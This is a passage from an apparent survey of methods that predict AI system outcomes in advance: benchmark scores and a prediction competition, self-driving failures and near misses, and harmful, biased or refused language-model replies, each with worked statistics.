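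Schellaert and colleagues acknowledge that this example is exaggerated. They gave the network each instance's group and limited its outputs to between 0 and 1, so it didn't have to learn the ceiling from data. Real benchmarks don't label their groups so clearly. The formula they suggest can also mislead, because it averages the most likely score for each instance. If a model has a 0.95 chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 0.60 chance on a hard one, success is the most likely result for both, so the formula would forecast 100% accuracy for any mix of the two. Averaging the probabilities of success instead avoids this error.

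Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, tested a related idea on real models. They gave each model one ability and each question a difficulty, and found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The forecast for a benchmark of N questions is:

(1/N) × Σ σ(dⱼ × (θ − zⱼ))

Here θ (theta) is the predicted ability, zⱼ is the difficulty of question j, and dⱼ is how sharply that question separates strong models from weak ones. Σ means the sum over all the questions, and σ is the logistic function. A gain in ability helps much more on some questions than on others, as with the strong and weak models in routing, and a curve fitted to the averages can't show this.

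The data came from 6,612 saved versions of models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of text. Truong and colleagues wanted to use small models to predict which mixtures would work best at the largest size. They used five mixtures to estimate the question parameters and tested the method on the other 20, with only 50 questions per benchmark for each model. The method matched the best conventional scaling law on three benchmarks and beat it on four. It found no useful trend on the remaining three, because nearly all the questions were similarly difficult and so gave little information about ability.

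This method can forecast a new model's results only on questions that earlier models have already answered, so it doesn't work for a completely new benchmark. We also don't know how well it works for models much larger than 1 billion parameters.

Another option is to predict a model's missing benchmark scores from its scores on other benchmarks and other models' scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested this in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. The median error fell from 5.8 to 4.7 points as the number of models with known scores on a benchmark rose from 5 to 20. But the ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time were still typically 23 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

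### The NeurIPS 2026 competition

The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, tests predictions on benchmarks that the entrants haven't seen. Stanford AIMS Lab gives each submitted program a description of an AI system and a question, and the program returns the probability that the system's answer was correct. The description includes the system's name, provider, release date and reasoning effort. It also includes the software around the model, so a model that runs in two set-ups counts as two systems.

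The program starts with no results from the hidden benchmark. It can then reveal whether the system answered a question correctly, for up to 31 questions per system and benchmark. The questions arrive one at a time, and the program either reveals the result or skips the question permanently. These questions come from the half of the benchmark that doesn't count towards the score.

The organisers measure the Brier score after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 revealed answers and combine the six values into the area under the learning curve, or ALC:

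ALC = 0.1 × B₀ + 0.2 × B₁ + 0.2 × B₃ + 0.2 × B₇ + 0.2 × B₁₅ + 0.1 × B₃₁

A lower ALC is better. Half of the weight goes to predictions made with three answers or fewer, which rewards programs that need little evidence. A program that always predicts 0.5 has an ALC of 0.25. In the organisers' illustration, a program whose Brier score falls from 0.22 to 0.09 has an ALC of 0.14.

AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* gives 20 November 2026 as the submission deadline. Final results were not available in early December, so the scores below come from trial runs and the entrants' own tests.

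Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, entered a program that ignores the text of the questions. It starts with an expected success rate m, based on public results, and treats it as worth two answers. After n revealed answers, of which s were correct, it predicts:

(2m + s) / (2 + n)

If m is 0.6 and two of the first three answers are correct, the prediction is 3.2 / 5, or 0.64. The program gives the same prediction for every question in the benchmark. Its ALC was 0.188 in its one online trial.

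In tests on 79 public pairs of a system and a benchmark, the program's Brier score fell from 0.253 with no answers to 0.174 with 31. Starting from 0.5 instead of the expected rate gave almost the same ALC (0.1996 compared with 0.2003), so the public results added nothing on average. Error in the rate estimated from 31 answers accounts for only about 0.005 of the final Brier score, and the other 0.17 or so comes from differences between questions and from chance. A program can reduce the score much further only by predicting which questions the system will get wrong.

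### What a language model already knows

In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to make the first prediction. They gave Claude a system's name, a few public facts about it and some sample questions, and asked what share of the benchmark the system would answer correctly. Their program moves this estimate a quarter of the way towards 0.5 and gives it the same weight as four observed answers. If Claude estimates 0.9, the program starts at 0.8. If the system then gets two of its first four answers right, the prediction becomes (2 + 4 × 0.8) / 8, or 0.65.

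Shan and colleagues assessed these estimates by calculating how many of a system's own graded answers would give an equally accurate estimate of its success rate. On 277 pairs of a system and a benchmark from the competition's public data, Claude's estimate was as accurate as one based on four answers, although the 90% interval runs from 0 to 10. On 400 newly collected pairs, it was as accurate as one based on eight. The root mean squared error was 17 percentage points in the first set and 13 in the second, compared with 20 and 25 for always guessing 50%.

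Claude, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon also ranked systems fairly well. Given two systems on the same benchmark, they picked the better one 77% to 80% of the time, compared with 64% for always picking the newer one. Almost all of this ability came from knowing the system's name. In a separate test, Claude ranked 81.7% of pairs correctly with only the name and 82.0% with the full description.

This advantage mostly disappeared on new benchmarks. On eight benchmarks released after its training data ended, Claude ranked only 2 percentage points more pairs correctly than ranking by release date did (90% interval −1 to +6). For systems newer than its training data, its advantage was 8 points, but this was because it rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems above those of other developers. Within either group, it was no better than ranking by release date. The most accurate way to rank these newer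 systems was by their published scores on other benchmarks, which got 83% of pairs correct.

Claude may have memorized published results for the older benchmarks, or it may have had more information about how strong the older systems were. Shan and colleagues can't tell which. Either way, the estimate of four to eight answers applies to familiar systems and benchmarks, and a developer with a new benchmark shouldn't rely on it.

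In five trial runs on hidden competition benchmarks, programs that used Claude's estimate had an average Brier score of 0.199 before the first answer, compared with 0.250 for guessing 50%. The estimate improved the prediction in 33 of 39 cases. In simulations, its benefit faded after about seven revealed answers, when the system's own results were more informative. On eight benchmarks that the team had kept out of development, the estimate helped on some and hurt on others, with no measurable difference overall.

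The trial scores can't show whether the entry by Shan and colleagues is better than the one by Ergun and colleagues, because each run uses different systems and questions. The final version of the Shan entry scored 0.181, 0.130 and 0.164 in three runs of the same program. Earlier versions without Claude's estimate scored between 0.158 and 0.170. These scores look better than some of the final version's, but the earlier versions may only have had easier cases.

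Claude predicted differences between systems much better than differences between questions. On four of five large benchmarks, its accuracy estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but its difficulty ratings explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. The fifth benchmark, a test of factual recall, was the exception. In simulations, adding the difficulty ratings lowered the ALC by about 0.002, while adding the accuracy estimate lowered it by 0.007.

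Each rating was a single number from 0 to 100 for a typical system, so it couldn't show that a question is hard for one system and easy for another. Demand levels can show such differences, and in the general scales study they predicted success on new benchmarks better than a single difficulty rating did. *Beyond Scores* (2026) found that detailed ability profiles estimated on one maths benchmark predicted a model's answers on another with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81. Combining such profiles with an advance estimate of the system's accuracy could improve both parts of the prediction, but neither of these two competition entries did this.

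## Predicting the safety of self-driving cars

To build an assessor that predicts the safety of a car journey, an example that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use, a developer would have to decide exactly what goes into each evaluation record. An invented record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Driving system | Software version 14.2, sensor set B |
| Route | 12 km, 31 junctions, 4 left turns across traffic |
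| Departure | Friday, 17:30, shortly before sunset |
| Weather forecast | 70% chance of heavy rain |
| Expected traffic | Heavy, based on past Fridays |
| Outcome | No collision, one near miss, no human takeover |

The record should include the driving software because different systems fail in different places. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) ran two driving systems on the same 120 simulated routes. InterFuser committed infractions on 17 routes and Transfuser on 9. Weather also matters. When Naziri and Stocco added fog and heavy rain to short stretches that the systems had driven safely, 46 collisions occurred.

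The outcome is the hardest part to define. A developer has to decide whether to count a collision that another driver caused, and how close two vehicles must come for it to count as a near miss. California has an official definition for takeovers. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), manufacturers testing there must report each "disengagement", when the technology fails or the test driver has to take control for safety. In the two years from December 2017, Waymo and Cruise each had about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles. At that rate, a ten-mile journey has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of one.

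An assessor could also predict the risk of each stretch of road and add the risks up. Suppose a route has 40 ordinary stretches, each with a one in a million chance of a dangerous event, and two difficult junctions, each with a 30 in a million chance. The total risk is about 100 in a million. A detour that avoids both junctions but adds 20 ordinary stretches would have a risk of about 60 in a million, which is 40% less.

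### Before departure

A prediction is fully anticipatory only if it is made before the journey, when the owner can still wait, take another route or stay at home. With a few seconds' warning of a failure, the car can only slow down, stop or hand over to a human.

Few studies try to predict how safe a self-driving car's trip will be before it departs. *Don't Get Yourself into Trouble!* (2021) comes closest. Its planner chooses the safest of several ways through a crowded area. It estimates the probability of a bad outcome from the number of pedestrians, the day, the time and the weather, and combines this with the expected loss, valuing a human life at $10 million. Using it before departure would require a forecast of the number of pedestrians. *Driving Safety Prediction and Safe Route Mapping Using In-vehicle and Roadside Data* (2022) combines past crash counts with predicted traffic conflicts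 to give each road segment a risk score, which drivers can use to plan trips. But these scores are for human drivers, and a self-driving car may have trouble on different roads. Neither method uses a description of the driving system, so neither could predict whether a software update will make a route safer.

### Predicting which scenes are difficult

Developers have made more progress with short scenes. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) used data from Waymo's fleet to predict how difficult a ten-second scene is. Waymo regularly replays recorded scenes in simulation with new versions of its planner, the software that decides how the car moves. The researchers trained a separate model to predict whether a replay would end in a collision or near miss caused by the planner.

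They used these predictions to choose training data for a new planner that learns by imitating recorded driving. The table shows how often this planner failed on a random sample of test scenes. A failure means colliding, leaving the road or leaving the planned route.

| Training scenes | Collisions | All failures |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| Random 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15% | 5.91% |
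| Hardest 10% | 1.23% | 3.10% |
| 10%, shifting gradually towards harder scenes | 1.25% | 2.92% |

The gradual shift gave the fewest failures overall. A planner trained only on the hardest scenes did well on hard test scenes, but on easy ones it did no better than a planner trained on the random sample, and sometimes worse. The new planner also collided more often in scenes with higher predicted difficulty, even though the difficulty model was not trained on that planner's results, so some of what makes a scene difficult is common to different planners.

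This model is external to the planner, but it can't assess tonight's journey in advance because its input includes how every road user moved during the ten seconds. Bronstein and colleagues suggest using it to find places where difficult scenes are common. A journey assessor could use a map of these places as an input.

The difficulty model also averages over many planners, whereas an assessor should predict the failures of a particular one. *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (2023) does this by testing the current driving system on a random sample of scenarios and training a predictor on its collisions. *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026) trains a model to predict how traffic will move and treats large prediction errors as a sign of a complex scene, so it needs no record of failures.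 This is closer to an out-of-distribution detector, since the car won't necessarily fail in a surprising scene.

### Choosing where to test

Naziri and Stocco's tool, Foresee, uses risk predictions to find failures in simulation. It starts with simulated drives that ended without a failure. From the recorded positions and movements, it finds moments when another road user came close to the car's path, or would have if the car had moved slightly differently. It ranks these moments by risk, cuts out a short clip around each of the highest-risk ones, and runs four altered versions of the clip, in which a nearby vehicle may be a different model or steer differently.

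The researchers compared this risk ranking with a simpler proximity ranking, which takes the moments when another road user was within a set distance, in the order they occurred. These are the results for ten-second clips:

| Driving system | Most moments tested per drive | Proximity ranking: collisions (moments) | Risk ranking: collisions (moments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 1 | 9 (90) | 24 (88) |
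| InterFuser | 2 | 19 (181) | 57 (174) |
| InterFuser | 4 | 30 (335) | 93 (274) |
| Transfuser | 1 | 12 (104) | 13 (81) |
| Transfuser | 2 | 17 (203) | 22 (132) |
| Transfuser | 4 | 34 (384) | 28 (179) |

With up to four moments tested per drive, the risk ranking found almost four times as many collisions per moment as the proximity ranking for InterFuser, and almost twice as many for Transfuser. The proximity ranking found more collisions in total for Transfuser, but it used more than twice as many moments. It is also a weak baseline because it doesn't put the closest encounters first.

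An exhaustive search of the InterFuser drives found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours of simulation. Foresee found about 40% as many in 6.4 hours, which would save a developer looking for bugs a lot of time. But these collisions occurred after the researchers had altered the traffic, so the counts don't show how often the car would crash in normal use. Foresee is external to the driving system, but it needs data from a finished run, whereas an assessor makes its prediction before the system runs.

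### Seconds before a failure

Most work on driving failures tries to warn of them while the car is moving. In an early example, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) recorded where a camera-based driving model disagreed with human drivers and trained a second model to predict these disagreements. *Arguing Machines* (2017) compared Tesla's Autopilot with a separately trained steering network and treated disagreement as a warning. According to Kuhn's *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), this method predicted Autopilot disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy.

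Kuhn's own predictors were trained on data from BMW test drives around Munich, with 2,549 ten-second sequences that ended in a takeover and the same number of undisturbed ones. Accuracy was 78.8% with vehicle data such as speed and steering angle, 79.6% with the car's planned path, 85.1% with camera images and 89.1% with all three. When predicting seven seconds ahead, the combined predictor caught over 86% of takeovers and falsely flagged just under 15% of undisturbed driving. An earlier version without the planned path, described in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020), falsely flagged 20%.

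These predictors are external, since they treat the car as a black box. In TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, the group's leader, Eckehard Steinbach, says "we completely ignore what the car thinks". That was true of the 2020 version, but Kuhn later added the planned path, which the driving system produces.

The accuracy figures come from data in which half of the sequences end in a takeover, but almost none do on a real drive. If the car checked every ten seconds and falsely flagged 15% of ordinary driving, the driver would get 54 false alarms an hour.

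*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested takeover prediction under more realistic conditions, using 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people with driver assistance. When predictors had data on the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, the best one had an average precision of 0.51, compared with 0.12 for guessing. But they were mostly detecting takeovers that had already begun. Without those data, and at least a second before the driver acted, the best result was 0.07, compared with 0.035 for guessing. With one false alarm an hour allowed, predictors caught 28% of takeovers with the driver's inputs and at most 2% without them.

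Kuhn's results may be much better partly because the takeovers were of a different kind. Test drivers intervened when a prototype was in trouble, whereas an ordinary driver may take over just to leave the motorway, which is hard to predict from the traffic.

The BATON study also tested predictions from openpilot, a driver assistance system whose driving model estimates the probability of its own disengagement. On the few test routes with these estimates, their average precision was 0.29, compared with 0.77 for an external predictor. However, the external predictor received the driver's inputs, so this doesn't show that it was better at anticipating takeovers.

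### Internal signals

Other predictors use the driving system's internal activations. *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple probe on the parts of a driving network that represent other road users, the car itself and the road. In simulation, the probe predicted collisions and traffic violations up to two seconds ahead. The baseline below is an external monitor that measures how much the car's plans and controls have recently changed.

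| Driving system | AUROC, internal probe | AUROC, changes in plans and controls |
|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 |

The probe's advantage was less consistent once the researchers fixed the alarm threshold in advance, as a car maker would have to. On DriveTransformer, the probe caught 44% of failures and raised false alarms on 5.2% of frames, while the external monitor caught 60% and raised false alarms on 4.3%.

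*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether internal signals improve on a strong external predictor. For the driving system VAD, the task was to predict when the planned path would be more than two metres off on average. A probe on internal signals had an AUROC of 0.868, while a predictor using the car's motion, its driving command and its planned path reached 0.924. Adding the internal signals to the external predictor did not improve it by a statistically clear amount. The planned path helps determine the error in this test, which could favour the external predictor, but the result was the same for outcomes that depend on nearby vehicles and road edges. An outside auditor may therefore not need access to the network's internals, at least for this system.

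The better predictor in this test needs the planner's output, so it is closer to a verifier than to an assessor.

### When dangerous journeys are rare

Suppose that one journey in 10,000 is dangerous, and that an assessor flags 90% of dangerous journeys and 1% of safe ones. These are the results for a million journeys:

| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

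The assessor raises about 111 false alarms for each dangerous journey it correctly flags, although its AUROC is about 0.945. AUROC doesn't depend on how common dangerous journeys are, so a high AUROC doesn't rule out this many false alarms.

Whether 111 false alarms are too many depends on what happens to a flagged journey. Under the rule for rejection, cancelling every flagged journey is worthwhile if a dangerous journey does more than about 112 times as much harm as a cancellation, which could well be true if the danger is a serious crash. If the car can take a slower road instead, flagging 1% of journeys is a small inconvenience compared with avoiding 90% of the danger.

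The same error rates are harder to accept in a warning system that runs during the drive. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) found that openpilot came within a tenth of a second of a collision in about one in 10,000 ten-second simulations. A predictor that checks every ten seconds and falsely flags 1% of checks would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

A useful assessor can have nearly the same Brier score as a useless one. An assessor that predicts zero risk for every journey scores 0.0001, which looks excellent, but it identifies no dangerous journeys. One that gives the correct average risk for each group, about 0.9% for flagged journeys and 0.001% for the rest, scores 0.0000992. That is less than 1% better, even though it has flagged 90% of the dangerous journeys. If it instead gives every flagged journey a risk of 100%, its score is 0.01, a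 hundred times worse than always predicting zero risk. Testers should therefore also report the share of dangerous journeys caught and the number of false alarms per catch.

Rare events also make calibration difficult. Bronstein and colleagues trained a model on 5,600 collisions and near misses and 80,000 safe scenes, after discarding the vast majority of the safe ones. Discarding them helps the model learn to recognize danger but makes its scores far too high to use as probabilities. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a risk of about 1 in 700, assuming the model was calibrated on its training mix. The researchers left the scores uncalibrated because adjusting them to such a low rate was numerically unstable. They only needed a ranking to choose training scenes.

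### Near misses as a substitute

If 1 in 10,000 journeys is dangerous, a developer needs about a million journeys to record 100 dangerous ones, and a software update may make those records out of date. Developers therefore often predict more frequent events instead. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) describes the reasoning as a safety pyramid, with many near misses at the bottom and a few fatal crashes at the top. A common measure is time-to-collision, the time left until two road users collide if neither changes course or speed.

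*From Lagging to Leading* (2026) studies hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on stretches of road, because local roads can take years to produce enough crashes for a reliable estimate. It notes that researchers still debate when such substitutes for crash counts are valid.

Using near misses to predict crashes assumes that the two have the same causes and that near misses turn into crashes at a similar rate everywhere. Suppose one near miss in 1,000 becomes a crash by day and one in 200 at night. Per 10,000 journeys, a day route with 10 near misses would have 0.01 expected crashes, and a night route with 4 would have 0.02. An assessor trained on near misses would rate the day route as more dangerous, even though the night route has twice as many expected crashes.

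According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), there is also no agreed time-to-collision threshold for danger, except at very low values, and countless encounters under 1.5 seconds end safely. The paper describes near-miss measures as reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk. In Naziri and Stocco's simulations, some scenes with a time-to-collision above 30 seconds still led to crashes after small changes to the traffic, so a simple threshold can miss dangerous scenes too.

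A software update can also change how well hard braking predicts crashes. If a developer makes the car brake more gently, hard braking will become rarer even if crashes don't. Takeovers have a similar weakness because they depend on the driver's judgement. Kuhn points out that not every takeover prevented a crash, and a nervous driver will take over more often in the same car. Once the car runs without a driver, there are no takeovers to record. A developer can train an assessor on these substitutes, but should check its predictions against actual crashes as crash data accumulates.

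### Fixed operating limits

A fixed limit such as "daylight only" is a much simpler way to avoid dangerous journeys. If a car fails only at night, like the predictable one in the PredictaBoard example, this rule prevents every failure. Usually, though, it cancels many more safe journeys than a good assessor does for each dangerous one it avoids. Suppose 30% of journeys are at night, and they include 60 of the 100 dangerous journeys in every million. The rule cancels 300,000 journeys to avoid those 60, or about 5,000 safe journeys for each dangerous one, compared with 111 for the assessor.

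A fixed limit can also miss the conditions that cause failures. In the openpilot simulations, some types of failure involved direct sunlight, so a rule limiting the system to daylight would not have ruled them out.

A fixed limit is easier to audit than an assessor. Anyone can check whether the car drove after sunset, and the rule works the same way after a software update. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 50,000 of the journeys an assessor accepts is dangerous, an auditor needs about 150,000 accepted journeys without a dangerous event, and may need to repeat the test after each update.

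A car maker can combine fixed limits with an assessor that can reject further journeys within those limits. An error by the assessor could cancel a safe journey or allow a dangerous one, but it could never send the car out in conditions that the limits forbid.

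## Predicting toxic, harmful and biased outputs

A language model can predict the next word well without estimating how toxic its whole reply will be. If a prompt begins a crude joke, the model may correctly give an insult a high probability, but that probability doesn't measure how offensive the insult is. The next-word probabilities do determine how often replies will be toxic, but working that out requires generating many replies and scoring each one. Zhou and colleagues call predicting whether an outcome is acceptable an "alternative" problem, separate from the "base" problem the system was built to solve. An external assessor trained on scored replies can address the alternative problem directly.

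The evaluation records keep the same form except for the score, which could be a toxicity score from 0 to 1 or a label showing whether the model refused. Predicting unequal treatment of two groups takes two predictions, one for each group, because unequal treatment is visible only when replies are compared.

### Prompt filters and assessors

Many services already run a filter that blocks harmful prompts, but the filter gives a prompt the same verdict whichever model will answer it, and models differ a great deal. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, ran prompts 100 times each on two small models. One prompt produced toxic text in 27 runs on Llama 3.1-8B and 3 runs on OLMo-2-1B, while another produced it in 19 runs on both. For the first prompt, a good assessor would predict a 0.27 probability of toxic text from Llama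 and 0.03 from OLMo.

Training also changes the risk. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports a toxicity probability of 98.75% for Llama 3.1-8B on toxic prompts, but 62.79% for the version trained to follow instructions.

### Evidence on harmful replies

There is little direct evidence on whether assessors can predict toxic, harmful or biased outputs, because most published work on assessors concerns correctness. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that PredictaBoard could use safety or bias scores, but they tested it only on correctness. The closest studies test predictions of harmful outputs only in part.

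*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a particular model's finished reply will be harmful. The researchers had Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answer 550 harmful requests from the HarmEval test, and three other language models judged the replies. All three judges rated 159 of Llama's replies harmful, but only 9 of Qwen's. A filter that blocked all 550 requests would correctly identify them as harmful, but most of the replies it prevented would not have been.

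The predictor ForeSight reads the model's internal activations just after the first token of the reply. It keeps the activations that best separate harmful replies from harmless ones and averages those that behave alike, which reduces 92,160 numbers to 648 for Llama on HarmEval. A small neural network then estimates the risk of a harmful reply.

ForeSight correctly classified 79.1% of Llama's test replies, compared with about 60% for calling every reply harmless. Two much larger language models, which read the prompt and the first ten tokens of the reply, reached 75.6%, a difference of three replies out of 86. ForeSight's accuracy for Qwen was 98.9%, but the published scores imply that only one of Qwen's 94 test replies was harmful. ForeSight flagged that reply and one harmless one, so calling every reply harmless would have been equally accurate.

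Performance also fell on unfamiliar prompts. ForeSight's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 71.8 for Llama on the other four test sets when ForeSight was trained on the same set it was tested on, and 59.3 when it was trained only on HarmEval. Like a prompt filter, it raised some false alarms on sensitive prompts that got safe replies.

ForeSight isn't strictly an assessor, because it needs the first output token. It was less accurate when given activations from before that token, but Wang and colleagues didn't retrain it for this test, so the earlier activations may hold more information than it could use.

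Goethals and colleagues made a cruder prediction, using only the wording of the prompt. They had OLMo write news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled each story left, centre or right. By masking words one at a time, they found 20 that often tipped stories to the right. They then picked 100 new headlines containing many of these words, and OLMo's stories from them leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. When the researchers replaced the words with synonyms, the 49.8% fell to 31.4%.

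This prediction was made before the model ran and without access to its internals, so it is closer to an assessor than ForeSight is. But a word list that moves the rate by 11.5 percentage points is of little use for predicting the result for any single story. The influential words also differed somewhat between the two models, as one would expect if each model needs its own records.

### Predicting refusals

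Refusals are easier to predict, probably because they are the model's own behavior, while toxicity depends on how people judge a reply. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, before any output. A probe made a prediction only when its confidence exceeded a threshold that had given at least 90% accuracy on validation data. On a mix of malicious and harmless requests, it made predictions for 83% of them and was right over 90% of the time. However, the researchers had instructed the model to refuse malicious requests, so a good prompt filter might have done almost as well.

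Ashok and May also found that probes fail when the answer depends on information the model lacks. For example, if a model hasn't learned that two medicines are dangerous together, its internal state contains no sign that its advice to combine them is harmful. An assessor could still learn to predict the harm from records in which a pharmacist graded similar advice.

Models can often predict their own refusals without a probe. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and two paraphrases of each, then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation.

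| Model | Accuracy, all requests | Accuracy, requests refused 20–40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% |

A developer may not need an external predictor of refusals for clear cases. The models were much worse at predicting their own refusals on requests they refused only some of the time, where the outcome is partly chance. Llama predicted far more refusals than it made, and an assessor could correct this bias using past records.

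The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, such as declining one part of a request and helping with another. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "partial refusal" for a reply that complies but adds a disclaimer. An assessor trained on one definition could mislead someone who uses the other.

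### Comparing the treatment of two groups

A single reply can be toxic, but unequal treatment only shows up across many replies. Suppose people ask a language model whether to apply for a loan, and a reply scores 1 if it encourages them. An assessor predicts the scores for four pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ only in the applicant's name, which suggests group A or group B.

| Applicant's situation | Group A | Group B | Difference |
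|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, small loan | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Steady income, large loan | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Irregular income, small loan | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Irregular income, large loan | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

The assessor predicts that the model will encourage group B applicants less often than group A applicants, especially those with irregular incomes who want small loans. One discouraging reply to such an applicant would not prove bias, since group A applicants in the same situation also get one 30% of the time.

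The prompts from the two groups have to match in what they ask for. Suppose another model encourages 90% of people who want small loans and 50% of those who want large ones, whatever their group. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B want small loans, the model will encourage 82% of group A and 66% of group B. This 16-point gap comes entirely from the difference in the loan sizes requested.

Directly measuring the difference in the table takes many runs. Even with 50 runs of each of the eight prompts, the margin of error for the average difference is about 8 points. An assessor could reduce this work for new prompts, but only if its features include the name. An assessor given only the income and loan size will always predict equal treatment, however biased the model is.

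The same reply can be safe for one user and harmful to another. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates how likely advice is to harm a particular user, and its highest likelihood rating covers advice such as telling someone with no income to take on major debt. To predict that kind of harm, an assessor needs both the prompt and a description of the user.

### Cooperation between agents

Some outcomes depend on how several AI systems behave together. In the Melting Pot contest, teams entered populations of software agents, which had to deal with unfamiliar agents in 51 simulated social situations. Tešić and colleagues trained assessors to predict the score, which was the average reward of the entered agents, from the kinds of cooperation each situation required, such as following conventions or returning favours. For most entries, the assessors did better than always guessing the average score, but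 for several they explained little of the variation.

The test was also easier than predicting behaviour in a new situation. Each situation supplied up to 16 results, and the researchers split the results at random, so the same situation could appear in both the training and test data.

The same study fitted a more interpretable model, which gives each entry a base chance ρ and an ability θ for each of seven demands. The model calculates an expected score from 0 to 1 by multiplying seven factors, using θ for each demand that is present and ρ for each that is absent. One entry had a base chance of 0.853 and an ability of 0.351 for following conventions. With no demands, its expected score is 0.853⁷, or 0.33. When it has to follow a convention, the score is 0.853⁶ × 0.351, or 0.14. For another entry, with values of 0.803 and 0.693, the scores are 0.22 and 0.19. The first entry's expected score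 is therefore higher than the second's when no cooperation is needed, but lower when a convention matters.

This pattern was common among the leading entries, and the winner used rules written by hand for particular environments. A high average score was therefore poor evidence that a population would cooperate.

### Learning the judge's mistakes

Toxicity and harm ratings have no fixed correct answers to check against, so people or, more often, another model must score the outputs. An assessor trained on a model's scores will learn that model's mistakes, which can be large. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), GPT-4 rated 30.8% of one model's replies as harmful, while human annotators rated 56.7% as harmful. An assessor that predicted GPT-4's labels perfectly would greatly underestimate how often people find the replies harmful.

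GPT-4 also gave lower figures than the annotators for the other three models in that study, but it ranked all four models in the same order as they did. An assessor trained on such labels might still rank risks usefully, and a developer could correct its probabilities with a sample of human labels. Suppose a judge misses 30% of toxic replies at random. A true risk of 0.20 will then appear as 0.14, which is easy to correct. But if the judge misses nearly all toxic replies in one language, the assessor will predict low risk for prompts in that language, and tests that use the same judge won't reveal the error.

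Caltech researchers warn that language models can make systematic errors when judging toxicity, because they learn their own idea of it during training. That idea may not match the definition they are given and may lean towards the majority's view. Models used as judges can also be better at labelling some models' replies than others'. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), GPT-4o's refusal labels had a quality score of 97 for one model's replies and 86 for another's.

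Dropping disputed cases makes the labels more reliable but the test less realistic. The ForeSight study's main results exclude 122 of Llama's 550 HarmEval replies because its three judges disagreed about them.

A developer could also predict which labels are wrong and have people check those. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) predict the errors of language models that decide whether posts and videos break content rules. Their predictor runs after the model's output and uses the probability the model assigned to its verdict, its stated confidence, and whether it reported missing evidence or an unclear rule. For GPT-4o-mini on text, the predictor's AUROC was 0.935, compared with 0.836 for the best simple confidence measure. On videos, the predictor had a lower AUROC than the best simple measure for six of nine models.

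Bachar and colleagues report that using the predictor to choose which verdicts people review cut the cost for GPT-4o-mini on text from $132 to $38. But their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, because it leaves the error out of the total and then also subtracts its cost. At their prices, the 148 reviews alone would cost about $89. Adding the cost of the errors that nobody reviewed brings the total to about $127, the same as trusting every verdict. The total for the simple measure is about $230, so the predictor chose better cases to review, but the reviews didn't save money at these prices. They leave predictions made before the output to future work.

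### Unequal errors between groups

An assessor can treat people unequally even if the subject system doesn't. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 10% of prompts in both standard English and a dialect. The assessor correctly predicts 80% of the harmful replies in both groups, but it was trained on few dialect prompts and raises more false alarms on them.

| Per 1,000 prompts | Standard English | Dialect |
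|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies prevented | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | 45 | 180 |
| Total rejected | 125 | 260 |

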